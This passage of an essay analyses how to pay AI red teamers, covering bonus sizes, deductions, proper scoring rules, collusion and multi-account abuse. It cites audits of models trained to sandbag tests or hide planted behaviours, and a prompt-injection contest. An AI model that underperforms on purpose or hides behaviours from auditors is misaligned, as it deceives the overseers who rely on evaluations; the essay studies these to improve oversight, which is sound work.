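Pay seems to have played no part in two research tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a small team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless decoys, some with odd behaviours meant to cause false alarms. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three decoys. With more methods and up to 80 more person-hours, it classified two correctly. Without decoys, the organisers would not have known how often the team raised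 false alarms.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Allowing ten guesses without a penalty for wrong ones is reasonable in a benchmark, but a person paid a bonus for one correct guess in ten would have no reason to leave out weak guesses.

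The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. A red teamer who finds most planted flaws may therefore miss most natural ones.

### Why rare flaws need large bonuses

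A report of no flaws could mean that the model is safe or that the red teamers didn't try very hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes a hypothetical red team of contractors and bounty participants, warns that red teamers may be under-motivated.

Yin and colleagues showed that paying people to check an AI's answers becomes more expensive as its mistakes become rarer. Their model doesn't cover red teamers, so applying it to them is an inference. If careful work costs a red teamer *c* more than idling and raises the chance of an accepted finding by *p*, the bonus for each one must be at least *c*/*p*. When flaws become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger.

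In the table, a careful hour takes effort worth $20 more than an idle hour, and an idle hour never finds a real flaw. The last column shows the average reward for a worthless submission if validators wrongly accept 1% of such submissions.

| Chance that a careful hour finds a flaw | Bonus needed | Chance of no bonus in 100 careful hours | Reward for a worthless submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | Almost none | $1 |
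| 2% | $1,000 | 13% | $10 |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | 82% | $100 |

The organiser still spends an average of $20 an hour on genuine findings, because it pays the larger bonus less often. But a careful red teamer could work for weeks without a bonus, and false reports become more profitable.

A contest can pay more for rare successes without anyone estimating their difficulty in advance. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest that gave bonus points for solving levels that few other teams solved. Under this scheme, careful people still earn nothing if nobody finds a flaw.

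Planted flaws can solve that problem. If the organiser plants a flaw in 20% of hour-long sessions and a careful red teamer finds it half the time, they have a 10% chance of earning the bonus in each session. A $200 bonus then pays $20 per session on average, which covers the $20 of effort however safe the real model is. But a fifth of the sessions no longer test the real model. Red teamers must also not be able to tell which sessions these are, and real findings should earn at least as much as planted ones.

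### A worked payment scheme

In an example scheme, the organiser hosts the model, logs every attempt and pays an hourly wage that it never reduces. It also pays a $60 bonus for each accepted submission and, for each rejected one, deducts $30 from bonuses the red teamer has already earned. Writing a submission takes $1 worth of time.

If validators accept a submission with probability *a*, sending it is worth on average

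60*a* − 30(1 − *a*) − 1 = 90*a* − 31 dollars.

| Chance of acceptance | Value without the deduction | Value with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $53 | $50 |
| 30% | $17 | −$4 |
| 2% | $0.20 | −$29.20 |

The deduction raises the minimum chance of acceptance that makes a report worth sending from about 2% to 34%, so red teamers lose money on average by sending doubtful reports.

Some of those reports are worth reading, even though the red teamer would do better not to submit them. If a confirmed finding of an unfamiliar harm is worth $1,000 to the organiser, a report with a 30% chance of acceptance is worth $300 on average, far more than the $15 of validators' time it might take.

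*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which covers studies of people making decisions with AI, advises researchers to examine which behaviour a bonus encourages and to test the bonus in a pilot. A pilot of this scheme should count the doubtful findings that red teamers decide not to send. The organiser could look for these findings in the logs or ask red teamers about them after the bonuses are final.

### A flat fee for doubtful reports

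One remedy is to let red teamers mark a report as doubtful. The organiser pays a flat $5 for any such report, whatever the validators decide, which leaves the red teamer $4 after the cost of writing it. A red teamer would then choose the ordinary bonus only when the chance of acceptance is above about 39%.

This brings back the report with a 30% chance, but a report with a 2% chance also earns $4. Someone who sent 100 worthless reports would make $400. The organiser could cap the loss by limiting each person to two doubtful reports per session, but a red teamer with three good ones couldn't send the third.

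For doubtful reports, a small bonus works better than a flat fee. If a doubtful report earns $20 when validators accept it and nothing otherwise, the red teamer gains an average of $5 when the chance of acceptance is 30% and loses an average of 60 cents when it is 2%. Red teamers would choose the ordinary $60 bonus, with its deduction, when they think the chance of acceptance is above about 43%.

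### Paying for stated probabilities

The organiser can also ask red teamers to state the probability that validators will accept each submission. If the organiser pays them using a proper scoring rule, the kind of formula used in peer prediction, they earn the most on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

The squared-difference rule from the peer prediction example would be a mistake here because it would pay people to write bad reports and predict their rejection. If the rule were scaled up to a maximum of $10, someone who sent a worthless report and honestly stated a 2% chance of acceptance would earn about $9.80 on average.

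A better rule pays nothing for a stated probability of zero. If the red teamer states *q*, the organiser pays 60(2*q* − *q*²) dollars for an accepted submission and deducts 60*q*² for a rejected one. When the true chance is *a*, the average payment is

60*a*² − 60(*a* − *q*)².

The second part is the cost of stating the wrong probability, which is zero when *q* equals *a*. An honest red teamer therefore earns 60*a*² on average, minus $1 for writing the report. If a report has a 30% chance, a red teamer who claims 90% loses $17.20 on average, while one who claims 30% gains $4.40.

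The next table compares the rules, assuming that red teamers choose whichever option pays them most and have earned enough to cover any deduction.

| Chance of acceptance | Bonus only | $30 deduction | Deduction or $5 flat fee | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $53 | $50 | $50 | $47.60 |
| 30% | $17 | −$4 | $4 | $4.40 |
| 2% | $0.20 | −$29.20 | $4 | −$0.98 |

Of these four rules, only the one using stated probabilities makes the doubtful report worth sending but not the worthless one. Under that rule, a report is worth sending if its chance of being accepted is above about 13%. Red teamers would therefore still send worthless reports if validators wrongly accepted more than about 13% of them.

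Few red teamers would want to work with the formula, but the organiser could offer three buttons instead.

| Button | If validators accept | If validators reject |
|---|---|---|
| Probably accepted (90%) | Gain $59.40 | Lose $48.60 |
| Uncertain (30%) | Gain $30.60 | Lose $5.40 |
| Long shot (10%) | Gain $11.40 | Lose $0.60 |

The best choice is always the button closest to the true chance of acceptance, so red teamers should switch from "uncertain" to "probably accepted" at 60%. Validators should not see which button the red teamer pressed, because that could influence their verdict. Afterwards, the organiser could send rejected long shots to a specialist.

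A badly chosen scoring rule can make it impossible to win by reporting honest probabilities. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the team could win only if it gave every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and every harmless one no more than 50%. A team that believed the probability for a model was 70% could win only by overstating or understating it.

Even a proper scoring rule rewards people for predicting the validators' verdict rather than the truth. A specialist who is certain that an answer is dangerous, but thinks validators have only a 10% chance of recognising this, would lose 40 cents by reporting it honestly. To keep such findings, the organiser needs better validators or an appeal to an expert. Overconfident people would also lose money until they learned to judge their chances, so a pilot should begin with practice submissions that don't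 affect pay.

### Collusion and multiple accounts

Friends who share a working attack could each claim $60 for it. Paying only the first person to find each distinct flaw would stop this, but it could make people rush out poor reports. The organiser logs every attempt, so it can use the time of the successful attempt to decide who was first, then give that person two days to write a report. Validators would still have to recognise reworded copies of the same attack.

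Multiple accounts are a more serious problem, because the organiser can deduct money only from people who have earned some. Suppose one person has 100 submissions, each with an independent 30% chance of acceptance, and the organiser settles bonuses at the end, with no account's bonus total allowed below zero. Under the $30 deduction, the person would lose about $42 on average by sending them all from one account. If they sent one submission from each of 100 accounts, they would avoid every deduction and make an average profit of $1,700.

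Stated probabilities have the same weakness. A red teamer with no earnings would do best to claim to be 100% sure of every submission, because an accepted one would earn $60 and a rejected one would lose them only the time spent writing it.

It would be better for newcomers to earn their first $60 to put at risk by finding a planted flaw than to receive it as a credit, because people could open accounts just to collect the credit. The organiser could then limit the probability each person states so that their balance covers the possible loss. Someone with $5.40 left, for example, could state no more than 30%. The organiser would still need to check identities and vary the planted flaws, or one person could use the same answer on every account.

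Red teamers could also collude with validators. Suppose three validators, chosen at random from a pool of 30, judge each submission by majority vote, and honest validators wrongly accept 5% of worthless submissions. If two of the 30 are accomplices who accept everything the sender submits, a worthless submission has about a 3% chance of acceptance. With six accomplices, the chance rises to about 14%. The sender would then still lose $19 on average under the $30 deduction, but would roughly break even under stated probabilities.

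These figures depend on assigning validators to submissions at random. If validators could choose what to judge, two accomplices would be enough to get any submission accepted. Red teamers also have to state their probabilities before they can learn who will judge their submissions.

As with forfeited deposits, the organiser has a financial reason to judge unfairly, because under the $30 deduction it is $90 better off rejecting a submission than accepting it. Rehse and colleagues argue that red teamers, validators and the organiser should ideally be independent of the model's developer. In this scheme, validators' pay should also come from a budget that doesn't grow when they reject more submissions.
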